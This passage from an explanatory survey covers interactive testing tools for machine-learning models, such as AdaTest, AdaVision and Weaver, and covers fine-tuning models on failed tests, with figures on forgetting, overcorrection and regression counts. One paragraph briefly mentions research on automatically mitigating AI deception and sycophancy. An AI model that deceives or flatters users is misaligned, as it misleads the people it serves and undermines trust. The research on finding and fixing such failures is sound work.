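Ribeiro and Lundberg also asked one bilingual person without technical training to test two other commercial systems, with 20 minutes for each, divided between the two tools. This person found 32 gender errors in translations from English into Portuguese with AdaTest and 4 without it. In a system that recognises names of people, they found 16 failures with AdaTest and none without it. The unassisted translation tests combined 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about family members and professions, whereas the failures found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates. This is an anecdote from one participant, but it shows that the extra failures were more than small variations on the same sentence.

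AdaTest also found failures that professional teams had missed. One team was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already tested it with CheckList and trained it on sentences written by GPT-3. Two members of the team used AdaTest for an hour and found many failures they hadn't known about, including some they thought they had fixed, on sentences like "John will wait for the decision".

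### What the comparisons leave out

AdaTest differs from CheckList and Dynabench in several ways at once, most obviously in using a language model to write the tests. The AdaVision study is more informative about the method itself, because people used the same image search in both rounds. In one round, Gao and colleagues switched off the suggested topics, the predicted labels and the use of earlier failures in the search. They randomised the order of the rounds and gave each person a different kind of object in each round. Of the comparisons with an older way of testing, this one is the fairest and shows the smallest gain.

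Gao and colleagues also defined failure strictly. An image classifier failed only if it named something that wasn't in the picture, and an object detector only if it missed every stop sign or bicycle present. People had to move on to a new topic after eight or ten failures, which kept them from raising their totals by staying with one easy fault. With the adaptive features, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one topic with that many failures, compared with 16 without them. Twelve participants found two or more such topics with the features, and only one did without them. On a five-point scale, participants rated the difficulty of the work at 3.05 with the features and 4.10 without. Still, 12 of the 40 found no such topic even with the features, so a single short session that finds nothing is weak evidence about the model.

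The AdaTest++ result is hard to interpret because the study did not compare how the same people would have done with the original tool. The six participants saved an average of 1.67 tests per minute, about half of them failures, and Rastogi and colleagues calculate a rate of 0.83 failures per minute. (The averages they give for the two tasks work out at 0.79.) That rate is within the range for AdaTest, but the AdaTest++ participants had broader tasks. They also created 27 topics of their own, of which only two overlapped, and this may be a more useful finding. If people notice such different things, a second tester may add more than the first would in another half hour.

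Yang and colleagues suspected that testers stay close to failures they have already found. Their tool, Weaver, uses 25 kinds of relation, such as "type of" or "motivated by", to ask a language model for subjects related to the task, then shows the tester a varied selection. Participants used it to test whether ChatGPT could tell which side a text took on feminism or climate change. After each 25-minute session, they had five minutes to list subjects worth testing in future.

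People listed 57.6 per cent more subjects with Weaver. Without it, the subjects they added later increasingly fell into groups they had already covered. Weaver's own lists contained 87 per cent of the subjects people thought of unaided for feminism and 91 per cent for climate change. The subjects missing from its lists were mostly very specific ones and combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries.

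However, the number of failures people found didn't change. Yang and colleagues expect a difference in longer sessions, when people without Weaver run out of ideas, but they didn't test this. Choosing subjects from a list is also easier than inventing them, and the study doesn't show that the model fails on any of the additional subjects.

Research on ordinary software gives another reason not to measure testing by the number of tests. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compares novice programmers who used a general AI assistant with others whose tool only commented on tests they wrote themselves. On one task, the assistant group submitted an average of 28.3 tests and the other group 12.0, but the larger test sets didn't cover significantly more of the program or detect significantly more faults. The result may not carry over to language models, because a programmer testing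 code has a specification, but it is a good reason to count distinct faults as well as failing tests.

All five studies of failure finding used target models from 2023 or earlier, so a team can't use their rates to predict how many failures per minute it will find in a current model.

### Looking only for failures

Rastogi and colleagues noticed that participants with a theory about the model tended to collect evidence for it. Two participants testing the question-answering bot suspected it couldn't do simple arithmetic. When it got a sum right, they didn't save the test, though the passing tests would have shown how much arithmetic it could do. One of them kept adding operations such as "+ 5" to a question until the bot failed. That approach can hardly disprove the theory, since almost any model will fail if the sum gets long enough.

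If a bot answers eight out of ten sums correctly and the tester saves only the two mistakes, the topic shows a failure rate of 100 per cent, and anyone who opens it later will conclude that the bot can't add. The eight passing tests could also have been used to check whether the bot still gets those sums right after a fix. Sorting tests by type of error encourages testers to save only failures, since a topic called "model cannot do math" has no obvious place for a correct answer.

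Participants seem to have dropped passing tests mainly when they were trying to confirm something. On average, each still saved 24 passing tests for the sentiment classifier and about 21 for the bot, almost as many as failing ones. AdaTest also skews the tree toward failures by showing testers the most likely ones first. For both reasons, the share of failing tests in a tree can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in use.

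A simple remedy is to ask for tests the theory predicts the model will pass, as well as tests it predicts the model will fail. The participant who asked the bot for proof of well-known facts also asked it for proof of things known to be false. AdaTest++ displays the number of passing and failing tests for each topic, which helps only if people save both kinds. Rastogi and colleagues recommend that future tools help testers look for counterevidence, but they didn't build or test such a feature.

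A tool can also influence testers by suggesting the verdict. AdaVision predicts whether each image is a pass or a failure, and users can skip the predicted passes once the predictions seem accurate enough. This saves time, but users may miss failures that the tool wrongly predicts to be passes. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 276 people looked for defects in video games, with or without help from AI. When the AI was wrong, people's decisions got worse. Judging sentences is a different task, but a tester who sees a suggested label could be misled in the same way.

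### Standards that change along the way

Khani and Ribeiro's mathematical description of CoDev assumes that every input has a true label and that the user can supply it. But people often work out what they want while they are labelling.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence of this problem, which they call *criteria drift*, in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine professional developers mark outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, as good or bad and settle on criteria for an automatic check. The model had been asked to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out what those criteria were while grading.

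Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they required only that most of the items be proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

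A tester who accepts and rejects suggestions makes the same kind of judgment as these developers, although they weren't running a test-and-fix loop. The consequences are worse if the judgments become training data. Suppose a tester decides after 30 tests that a plain report of bad news should count as neutral. Earlier tests of this kind are still labeled "negative", so a model trained on all the tests gets contradictory labels. Keeping the old rule for consistency is no better, because the model then learns a rule that the tester no longer believes in.

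Shankar and colleagues let people grade some outputs before choosing any criteria. Only two of the nine participants did so, and both found it useful. Another, who had started with the criteria, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Grading first helps only partly, because people who did it still refined their criteria later and sometimes changed old grades. A testing tool should therefore make it easy to revisit earlier decisions. Khani and Ribeiro report from a small pilot that working with CoDev helped users clarify their concepts, which suggests that some of this drift in criteria is useful.

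AdaTest++ adds a third label, "Not sure", to "Pass" and "Fail", and moves tests with that label to a separate folder for later. Rastogi and colleagues added it because they expected people to disagree about social questions and the task description to leave some cases open. They also cite 2014 work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, which found that people's idea of a category develops as they label, making their labels inconsistent.

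Participants used the label for about 3 per cent of the tests they saved for the sentiment classifier and 13 per cent of those for the bot. One uncertain case was "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which the classifier labelled positive. Another was a question that falsely stated "2 times 8 is 18" and "3 times 8 is 27", then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but ignores the pattern in the question. The instructions didn't cover such a case.

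The label revealed gaps in the task description, which a team can discuss before training. It also keeps doubtful answers out of the training data if the team excludes that folder. Rastogi and colleagues didn't compare the tool with and without the label, so its effect on the quality of the remaining labels is unknown.

### Whose judgment counts

A "not sure" option doesn't help much when two people are each sure of different answers. In Shankar and colleagues' study, all nine developers wanted a rule against hashtags, but they meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer didn't want the model to pick out Nike at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which only looked for the symbol and so matched only the second developer's grades. Either developer could have written a consistent set of tests, but the two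 sets together would have contained contradictions that neither could see from their own work.

Disagreement also affects the counts of failures. Rastogi and colleagues told people to count an answer as a failure if it was very likely to be false, but the failures they report include "The best band is probably Radiohead", which is a matter of taste. An answer naming the Alps as the most popular place for a skiing holiday ended up under "Not sure", although that claim can at least be checked. A looser or stricter reading of the instructions would have changed the rate of 0.83 failures per minute.

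Testers in the political study did less well when they spoke for other people. Ribeiro and Lundberg told participants to accept only statements they would find appropriate to post online themselves. For the opposite political side, participants had to imagine what someone on that side would find appropriate. Six other people then checked the failures for their own side and said whether they could see themselves posting the statements. They approved tests by people from their own side twice as often as tests by people from the opposite side. Both groups had tested the same two topics with the same tools, so the difference probably comes from what the testers wrote and accepted.

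The result suggests that a tester can find many failures on behalf of a group and still represent it badly, though six raters and one country's politics are a narrow basis for a general rule. If the group's members wouldn't write half of the test sentences, fixing the model's failures on those sentences helps them little, and the sentences they do write may remain untested. Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that it may be important to recruit testers from the groups a model affects, which is feasible because testers need little training to use AdaTest.

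A team could also have two people label the same tests separately and discuss their differences before fine-tuning. AdaTest++ has no special support for this. Testers can build on each other's topics, but the tool doesn't show who disagreed with whom. Rastogi and colleagues list better support for multiple testers as future work.

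## Fine-tuning the model on the tests it fails

A testing session produces a few dozen failures whose labels a person has checked. This is very little training data for a model like RoBERTa-Large, and all of it concerns one narrow subject. Careless training on it can make the model worse at its original task or teach it a shortcut, as in the immigration example.

### The recipe

Ribeiro and Lundberg tried the recipe on two versions of RoBERTa-Large. One was a sentiment classifier. They had trained the other on QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. For each model they chose six topics with high failure rates and repaired them as follows:

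1. Start the topic with five examples and run the testing loop to collect failures.
2. Load the latest *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's weights.
3. Mix the tests with an equal amount of the original training data.
4. Train until convergence, when further training brings no more improvement.
5. Run the testing loop again, add the new failures to the topic and return to step 2.

They stopped when new failures had become hard to find. By then, topics averaged about 42 tests for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment.

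Step 3 includes the original data to counter *catastrophic forgetting*, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989: a neural network that trains on new material can lose much of what it learned before. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on one small batch of examples at a time, regardless of the effect on other examples. If every batch consists of neutral statements about immigration, training can reduce the error about as well by making the classifier more likely to answer "neutral" to any sentence as by changing only its answers about immigration.

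With the mixture, the procedure minimises the average of two errors:

L = ½ · L_tests + ½ · L_original

If the model leans towards "neutral" in general, its error falls on the tests but rises on the original data, which contain many positive and negative sentences. A change limited to sentences about immigration lowers the error on the tests and barely affects the error on the original data, so training is more likely to produce that change. Using equal shares of tests and original data also gives the tests enough weight. If a team simply added 50 tests to 100,000 training examples, only about one example in 2,000 would be a test.

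Mixing the original training data with the tests can't prevent the model from learning a shortcut about immigration if the original data hardly mention the subject. Preventing that takes further tests, which must be new because tests the model has trained on can't be used to evaluate it. Ribeiro and Lundberg consider this a small loss because AdaTest produces replacements quickly, but it would be serious for a team that trained on a CheckList suite, which takes people a lot of work to write.

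### Why the first fix overcorrects

One of the topics for the duplicate-question model contained pairs such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable", which mean roughly the same thing and should be labeled "duplicate". CheckList had also included pairs in the opposite order, because a model might learn only to expect "more" in the first question and "less" in the second.

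After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained the model on this topic, the testing loop revealed new errors. The model now accepted pairs that ask for more of a quality and more of its opposite. It also accepted pairs about unrelated qualities, such as "more British" and "less American".

Every pair in the topic has the same correct answer, so nothing in it teaches the model when to say no. At least two simple shortcuts fit all the pairs. One looks only at whether the two qualities are opposites. The other looks only at whether one question says "more" and the other "less". Nobody has read these rules out of the model's weights, but they account for the errors, and they make it possible to work out which tests are missing:

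| Pair | Correct answer | If only opposites count | If only "more" and "less" count |
|---|---|---|---|
| more patient / less irritable | duplicate | duplicate | duplicate |
| less patient / more irritable | duplicate | duplicate | duplicate |
| more patient / more irritable | different | **duplicate** | different |
| more British / less American | different | different | **duplicate** |
| more patient / less patient | different | different | **duplicate** |

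The answers in bold are wrong. Adding "more patient / more irritable" with the label "different" rules out the shortcut about opposites but not the one about "more" and "less". Adding "more British / less American" rules out the shortcut about "more" and "less" but not the one about opposites. The next training set therefore needs both kinds of pair, with many different adjectives so that the model can't memorise them. To get all of these right, a model has to use the qualities and the direction together.

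The CheckList suite had no topic for either of the new errors. It had one for pairs like "more patient / less patient", and Ribeiro and Lundberg report that similar shortcuts caused failures on that topic. A team that only reran the suite might have noticed that something was wrong, but the testing loop produced the examples needed for the next fix.

### Accuracy outside the tests

A repaired model could do well on the topics it was repaired on and badly on everything else, so Ribeiro and Lundberg measured accuracy on each task's ordinary validation data and on a harder dataset from another source. The harder datasets were PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent, a sentiment benchmark. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained on all six topics at once, using either AdaTest's tests or 50 examples per topic from CheckList's templates.

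| Dataset | Before (%) | With CheckList data (%) | With AdaTest data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP validation | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment validation | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent, round 1 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

For duplicate questions, the CheckList and AdaTest training sets had about 300 and 250 examples respectively, so the amount of data can't explain the 21-point difference on PAWS. The difference is consistent with the shortcuts described above, since a model that accepts pairs because of their wording would do badly on PAWS, but Ribeiro and Lundberg don't analyse the errors. They also trained on several thousand labelled examples from Polyjuice, a tool that makes small changes to existing sentences, and accuracy on PAWS fell to 37.8 per cent.

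Even after the improvement, the model's accuracy of 53.8 per cent on PAWS is hardly better than tossing a coin. The fix also lowered accuracy on the ordinary question pairs in QQP from 91.9 to 91.1 per cent. Ribeiro and Lundberg call this loss negligible, but it was statistically significant and means about a tenth more errors. The slightly larger fall on the sentiment validation data was not significant, so it may have been due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a real loss.

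Ribeiro and Lundberg observed that the first rounds often lowered overall performance or left it unchanged, and that performance improved only after later rounds specified the right behaviour more fully. A team that judges the method after one round may therefore give up too early.

The product team from the previous section, which was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, had the same experience. One member spent about three hours on the debugging loop. The model had been missing tasks in passive sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week". After the fix, it also flagged plain descriptions as tasks, such as "the event will be attended by the dean", which the next round corrected.

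Few sentences in an email are tasks, so a model that never finds one would have high accuracy. Ribeiro and Lundberg instead report F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged sentences that really are tasks, with recall R, the share of tasks that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They collected and labelled two new datasets from sources that the team had not used for training. The model scored 65.6 and 66.0 out of 100 on them when trained on the team's earlier GPT-3 data, and 77.3 and 76.5 when trained on the AdaTest data. The team had used the same language model to produce both sets of training data, and came to believe that the model had almost certainly learned shortcuts from the earlier set. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because anyone who repairs a model a second time knows more about its weaknesses. Still, the gain is large for three hours' work, and the new datasets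 were not based on the topics in the test tree.

### Repairing an image classifier with 600 pictures

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14, the image classifier that people had tested with AdaVision, much more gently. They took 20 images from each of 30 topics, such as bananas on kitchen countertops, which the classifier often labelled "microwave". They kept the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, very low and stopped after five steps, instead of adding original training data. Taken literally, five steps with 16 images each mean that the model saw at most 80 of the 600 images in a training run.

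For comparison, they trained a copy on the same number of ordinary pictures of the same six kinds of object.

| Images used for evaluation | Before (%) | After ordinary pictures (%) | After AdaVision tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 30 topics | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Images for the same topics from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Five out-of-distribution sets, the six treated classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
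| The same five sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet, the original task | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

*Out-of-distribution* sets contain images that differ from the training data, such as sketches. The rise from 78.0 to 84.0 per cent applies only to the six classes of object that Gao and colleagues treated. Across all classes, the gain was half a percentage point.

Training on ordinary pictures (the middle column) accounts for about half of the improvement on the topics and two thirds of it on the treated classes in the out-of-distribution sets. Much of the apparent repair of specific faults therefore came from a little extra training on ordinary pictures of objects such as bananas and brooms. The failing tests helped most with unusual images. Gao and colleagues had also left other difficult topics for the same objects out of training, such as lemons on waffles. On these, the classifier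 improved from 61.0 to 74.7 per cent after training on the failing tests, compared with 65.6 per cent after training on ordinary pictures.

Gao and colleagues ran only one round, on six classes of a very large model. They warn that smaller models may forget more and may need original data mixed in. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which forgetting got worse as language models grew from one billion to seven billion parameters.

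### Which failures to fix first

More training data improves a model's performance on some topics but not others, and on some it helps only by making the model worse at everything else. *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) proposes a quick trial to find out which is the case for a topic before anyone spends hours labelling.

They sort validation examples into clusters and pick the clusters on which the target model does worst. For each cluster c, they train a new model M′ on the original data mixed with part of the cluster. They then compare it with the old model M on examples that neither has trained on:

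GC(c) = Acc(M′, c) − Acc(M, c)

IC(c) = Acc(M, D) − Acc(M′, D)

Acc is accuracy, and D is the full validation set. *Generalization in context* (GC) is the gain in accuracy on unseen examples from the same cluster, and *interference in context* (IC) is the loss in accuracy on the task overall. If accuracy on a cluster rises from 60 to 70 per cent while overall accuracy falls from 93 to 92.5 per cent, GC is 10 points and IC is half a point, so the cluster is worth fixing. If GC is close to zero, either the model has learned what it can from such examples or they are too hard for it.

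The clustering method greatly affected the results. He and colleagues got the best results when they grouped examples that the target model represents internally in similar ways. When they also required every example in a cluster to have the same label, accuracy on the sentiment clusters rose by an average of 13 points, but overall accuracy fell by 19. They attributed this to the label imbalance, which had probably just made the model more likely to give the shared label. The immigration topic in AdaTest's demonstration had the same weakness, because every test in it required the answer "not negative".

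On QQP, every way of clustering caused high interference, apparently because the labels were inconsistent. The annotators had marked "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" as different questions, but "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates. Adding examples of either kind would contradict part of the existing data, so He and colleagues recommend cleaning the labels instead. Inconsistent labels may also have contributed to AdaTest's small loss on the QQP validation data.

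For sentiment and natural language inference, 12 people then labelled new sentences written by GPT-3 for the chosen clusters. Average accuracy on those clusters rose from 81.5 to 83.0 per cent for sentiment and from 60.6 to 64.9 per cent for inference. Overall accuracy also rose slightly, by 0.55 points for sentiment and 0.16 points for inference. Some of the inference clusters were very small, so the figures for individual clusters mean little.

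The benefit depended on both targeting weak clusters and writing new sentences for them. In the sentiment task, training on the existing examples from the weak clusters without writing new ones lowered accuracy on those clusters to 80.5 per cent. Writing new sentences for randomly chosen examples lowered it to 78.9 per cent. In the inference task, enlarging the training set with automatic paraphrases of the failures lowered overall accuracy from 93.5 to 86.5 per cent.

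A team with an AdaTest tree could run the same trial on each topic by training the model on half of the topic's tests, then checking it on the other half and on the ordinary validation data. This requires one short training run per topic and no new labels.

### What else to put in the training set

Including original training data preserves the model's performance on the general task. Passing tests from the topic that are close to the failures, along with new tests that have the opposite label, keep the model from applying the correction too broadly. None of these studies varied the number of passing tests on its own, so there is no proven ratio.

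*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of thumb from a company that adapts small language models. A larger model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) analyses logged failures, writes training data and retrains the small model. For each hard case, it includes one corrected example and one similar input with a different correct answer. These contrasting inputs make up 25 to 35 per cent of the training set, and examples from earlier training make up another 10 to 20 per cent. No label may occur more than three times as often as any other.

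One classifier fine-tuned this way sorts customers' requests into 30 kinds and had got 453 of 2,999 wrong. Many errors came from relying on the words "how long" as a shortcut. Questions about flights and replacement bank cards often begin with those words, and the classifier mistook most of the ones it failed for questions about the time. After training on 1,254 examples, it got 450 of the 453 right. But the training set included corrected versions of those failures, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle new requests of the same kind.

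Even with contrasting examples, overcorrection remains common. When Atreja and colleagues' system added spam messages to help a filter catch more spam, the filter began to flag legitimate messages, so the system added difficult legitimate messages in the next round. Across all rounds, adding 55 targeted examples to 4,458 ordinary ones raised F1 from 0.983 to 0.997.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, some of which they had deliberately spoiled, for instance by changing "bought" to "didn't buy". Training on all the problems gave only about 64 per cent accuracy, even though every training example had a correct answer. Training on the clean problems alone gave 71.2 per cent, and training on the system's own selection gave 72.2 per cent. The last two results differ by about six questions out of 572, so most of the benefit came from leaving out spoiled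 problems. A tester who doubts whether a test is realistic can probably leave it out without losing much accuracy.

AdaTest's 50 per cent share of original data is high by recent standards. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that 1 per cent of *pretraining* data, the general text a language model first learns from, was enough to reduce forgetting considerably. But that study fine-tuned on whole domains of text, such as scientific papers. A set of 50 one-sided tests pushes the model in a single direction and may need more original data to offset it. Like AdaTest, He and colleagues used equal parts original and new data, but they raised the original share to two thirds when they combined the inference clusters, because the clusters interfered with one another. The original examples also need to be varied, since a model can overfit to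 a few that it sees repeatedly.

Old data may even help the model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that mixing in general text improved results on the target subject and reduced forgetting. They could also repeat a small training set up to 64 times before the model overfitted. They measured how well models predicted text, so the limit on repetition could be quite different for a classifier learning from 50 tests.

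Teams that fine-tune someone else's language model often can't get its original training data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that most developers keep at least part of it secret. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), text that the model generates before fine-tuning can replace this data without loss of performance. The paper also finds that any such mixture has a limit, because a small model that has already absorbed a very large amount of data may have to overwrite something to learn anything new.

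Adjusting the learning rate can also help protect the model's existing abilities. The method in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* lowers the rate while the model's error on the new data is high, because large steps are most likely to do damage then. AdaTest is designed to collect tests that the model gets badly wrong, so fine-tuning on them starts with high error. Experiments in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* covered new facts, rare languages and scientific reasoning, but nobody seems to have tried the method on a test tree.

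Finally, a team has to choose which version of the model each repair starts from. AdaTest continues from the previous checkpoint, while Atreja and colleagues return to the original base model each time and train it on the complete current dataset. Starting from the base model makes it easier to trace a new error to the data and to undo a bad fix, but it requires keeping the data from all earlier repairs. Atreja and colleagues don't compare the two options.

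### When to do something other than fine-tune on failures

He et al. regard targeted repair as a last step. If a model is weak on many groups of examples, it probably needs more or better general training data first. Tests can also lack the information that training requires. When AdaVision's users marked an object detector's answer as wrong, they didn't draw the correct box, so someone would have to add the right answers before fine-tuning on those tests.

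If a public benchmark already measures the failure, a team may be able to automate much of the repair. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that proposed training methods and data for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced the problems, largely preserved general ability and also worked on a benchmark held back from training. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers had only one attempt, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who can test a fix and revise it.

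Ribeiro and Lundberg mention adding a constraint as another alternative, without testing one. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) gives an example from a study that fine-tuned language models on a small artificial dataset. Its training objective adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary text:

L = L_new + λ · Σ D_KL(p_fine-tuned ‖ p_original)

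L_new is the error on the new examples. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The sum runs over the words of 100 sentences from Wikipedia and books, newly sampled for each update, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. These sentences don't need labels because the original model's predictions serve as the target. For the same reason, the penalty preserves the original model's mistakes on them. It also can't teach the model the limits of a new rule about immigration unless some of the sentences are about immigration.

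It is sometimes best to leave a failure alone. Of the three requests that Atreja and colleagues' classifier still got wrong, one, "tell me about today weather", was mislabelled in the data as a question about replacement cards. The system wrote 17 more examples for the other two and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the 453 failures fell from 99.3 to 98.5 per cent, a difference of about four requests that might be random variation between training runs. The extra examples had brought no visible gain, and the system went back to the earlier version.

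## Checking whether a fix broke what worked before

Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 tests. After a fix, it passes 50 of the 100 tests it used to fail, but fails 30 that it used to pass. Its accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 per cent, so a team that looks only at accuracy will release the new version, even though it is worse for anyone who relied on those 30 answers.

### Counting regressions

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each of the 30 tests a *negative flip*: the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. The 50 repaired tests are positive flips. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all tests that are negative flips:

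NFR = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of regressions by the number of tests the old model passed, rather than by all tests. This gives 30 / 900, or 3.3 per cent. The two rates are close when the old model is good and far apart when it is weak. If the old model had passed only 200 tests and the new model failed 30 of those, the regressions would be 3 per cent of all tests but 15 per cent of the tests the old model passed. A third measure is the share of the new model's errors that are regressions, here 30 out of 80.

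*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy before and after the fix isn't enough to work out any of these, because gains and losses cancel. A rise from 900 to 920 passed tests could involve no negative flips, or as many as 80 if the fix repaired all 100 failures. A team therefore has to save the old model's answer to every test and compare the two versions test by test.

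Retraining a model can flip some of its answers even when only the randomness in training changes. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images, giving a negative flip rate of about 5.2 per cent. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same effect in language models. When they retrained BERT, a Google model from 2018, on the Quora question pairs with a new random seed, accuracy changed by 0.2 points, but 2.32 per cent of the pairs flipped from right to wrong. Switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but the negative flip rate was eight times that gain.

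A count of 30 negative flips therefore needs a baseline. One baseline is a second copy of the old model, trained further with the same settings but only on the original data. If that copy also fails 25 or 30 tests that the old model passed, adding the failing tests to the training set probably caused few of the flips. Random flips are also a reason to continue training from the previous checkpoint, since retraining from the base model for every repair, as Atreja and colleagues do, is likely to change some answers at random each time.

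Guessing also flips answers between right and wrong. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options gets about 25 right. If it guesses again, it gets about 19 of those wrong and about 19 others right, although it has forgotten nothing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects its counts for this effect.

A topic has regressed if its failure rate rises past a chosen limit, or by more than chance can explain. *CASPER* (2026) cites an argument by Ma and colleagues that regressions are best measured on groups of related inputs, because single answers from a language model vary too much and one overall score doesn't show where the damage is. Xie and colleagues' results support this. They ran CheckList tests with 500 cases each and found that a model usually passed or failed almost all the cases in a test. BERT made no errors when an adjective was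 replaced by a synonym, but the larger BERT failed on 77 per cent of those cases, averaged over five training runs.

A few dozen tests are enough to detect a collapse of that size, but they can easily miss a smaller loss. A model that fails 6 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 50 tests in a row.

### What AdaTest fixed and broke

Ribeiro and Lundberg counted regressions by topic, using the CheckList suites for their two tasks. A topic failed if the model got more than 20 per cent of its tests wrong. Before repair, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39. They then fine-tuned each model on tests for up to six of the failing topics and counted how many topics in the whole suite went from passing to failing or from failing to passing.

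To guard against chance results, the researchers trained each repaired model with three random seeds and drew 5,000 bootstrap samples, resampling the predictions at random to see how much the failure rates vary. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because testing each of 53 topics at the usual 5 per cent level would have shown two or three changes even if nothing had changed. Their correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes below 5 per cent.

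Training on AdaTest's data fixed the topics used for training and several others, and in the vast majority of cases broke none. Training on examples from CheckList's templates often broke other topics, and results were similar with up to 500 examples per topic instead of 50. Tests from only the first round of AdaTest also tended to break topics, even though they were more varied than CheckList's, so variety alone doesn't explain why the full procedure did better. The later rounds, which test for errors caused by the first fix, seem to have mattered.

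Ribeiro and Lundberg also compared AdaTest with Polyjuice on the duplicate-question task:

| Training data | Labelled examples | Topics fixed | Topics broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTest | about 250 | 11 | 0 |
| Polyjuice | several thousand | 2 | 1 |

The training data covered only six topics, so at least five of the 11 topics that improved did so without training on tests of their own. The other 11 failing topics still failed.

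Ribeiro and Lundberg say in their abstract that AdaTest helps users fix bugs "without adding new bugs", but their experiment supports a weaker claim. A topic that goes from no errors to 19 per cent errors doesn't count as broken, although in a topic with 500 tests that would be 95 negative flips. They note that other thresholds, such as 10 per cent, gave the same ranking of methods, but any threshold leaves smaller amounts of damage uncounted. Topics that already failed couldn't count as broken either, so only 31 duplicate-question topics and 28 sentiment topics could have shown any damage.

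The suite also covers only topics that somebody thought of. After the repair, the model began to accept "more patient" and "more irritable" as duplicates, an error that no CheckList topic covered.

After the fix, accuracy on the ordinary question pairs fell by 0.8 points. The standard validation set has about 40,000 pairs, so on average the model got at least 320 pairs wrong that it used to get right, and more if it also corrected others. Ribeiro and Lundberg warn that AdaTest may have introduced bugs that neither the suite nor their other datasets caught.

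### When training on failures hurts elsewhere

A randomised experiment gives another reason for caution. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) hired 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned some to write questions that would fool a model, with a bonus for each success, and others to write ordinary questions without seeing a model. They then built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions per passage, so the sets differed only in how people had written the questions.

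Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions than models trained on ordinary questions, but usually did worse on 12 datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points on six.

Those models trained on the new questions alone, whereas a test-and-fix loop mixes in original data. Kaushik and colleagues tried that too, adding about 11,000 new questions to 23,000 original ones. The table compares RoBERTa after this training with RoBERTa trained on the original questions alone, counting the outside datasets on which its share of exactly correct answers rose or fell:

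| New questions added | Datasets with better results | Datasets with worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 2 | 10 |
| A random sample from people trying to fool BERT | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary questions | 8 | 4 |

Some of the differences are tiny, but adding only the failures clearly did the most harm, even though two thirds of the training data was original. The middle row includes questions that BERT answered correctly, so the comparison is some evidence for putting passing tests into the training set.

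The harm also depended on the starting model. BERT began with much lower scores on these datasets, and training it on the same mixture, with questions that had fooled BERT, improved its scores on ten of the 12. On one of the other two, SearchQA, its score fell from 11.3 to 8.7 per cent, while adding ordinary questions instead raised it to 13.6. Training on a narrow set of failures probably does more harm to a model that already does well on outside data.

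Kaushik and colleagues found that in one set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 in the matching set of questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably already good at dates, so people who wanted the bonus for fooling it asked about other things. Hill-climbing skews a test tree in a similar way.

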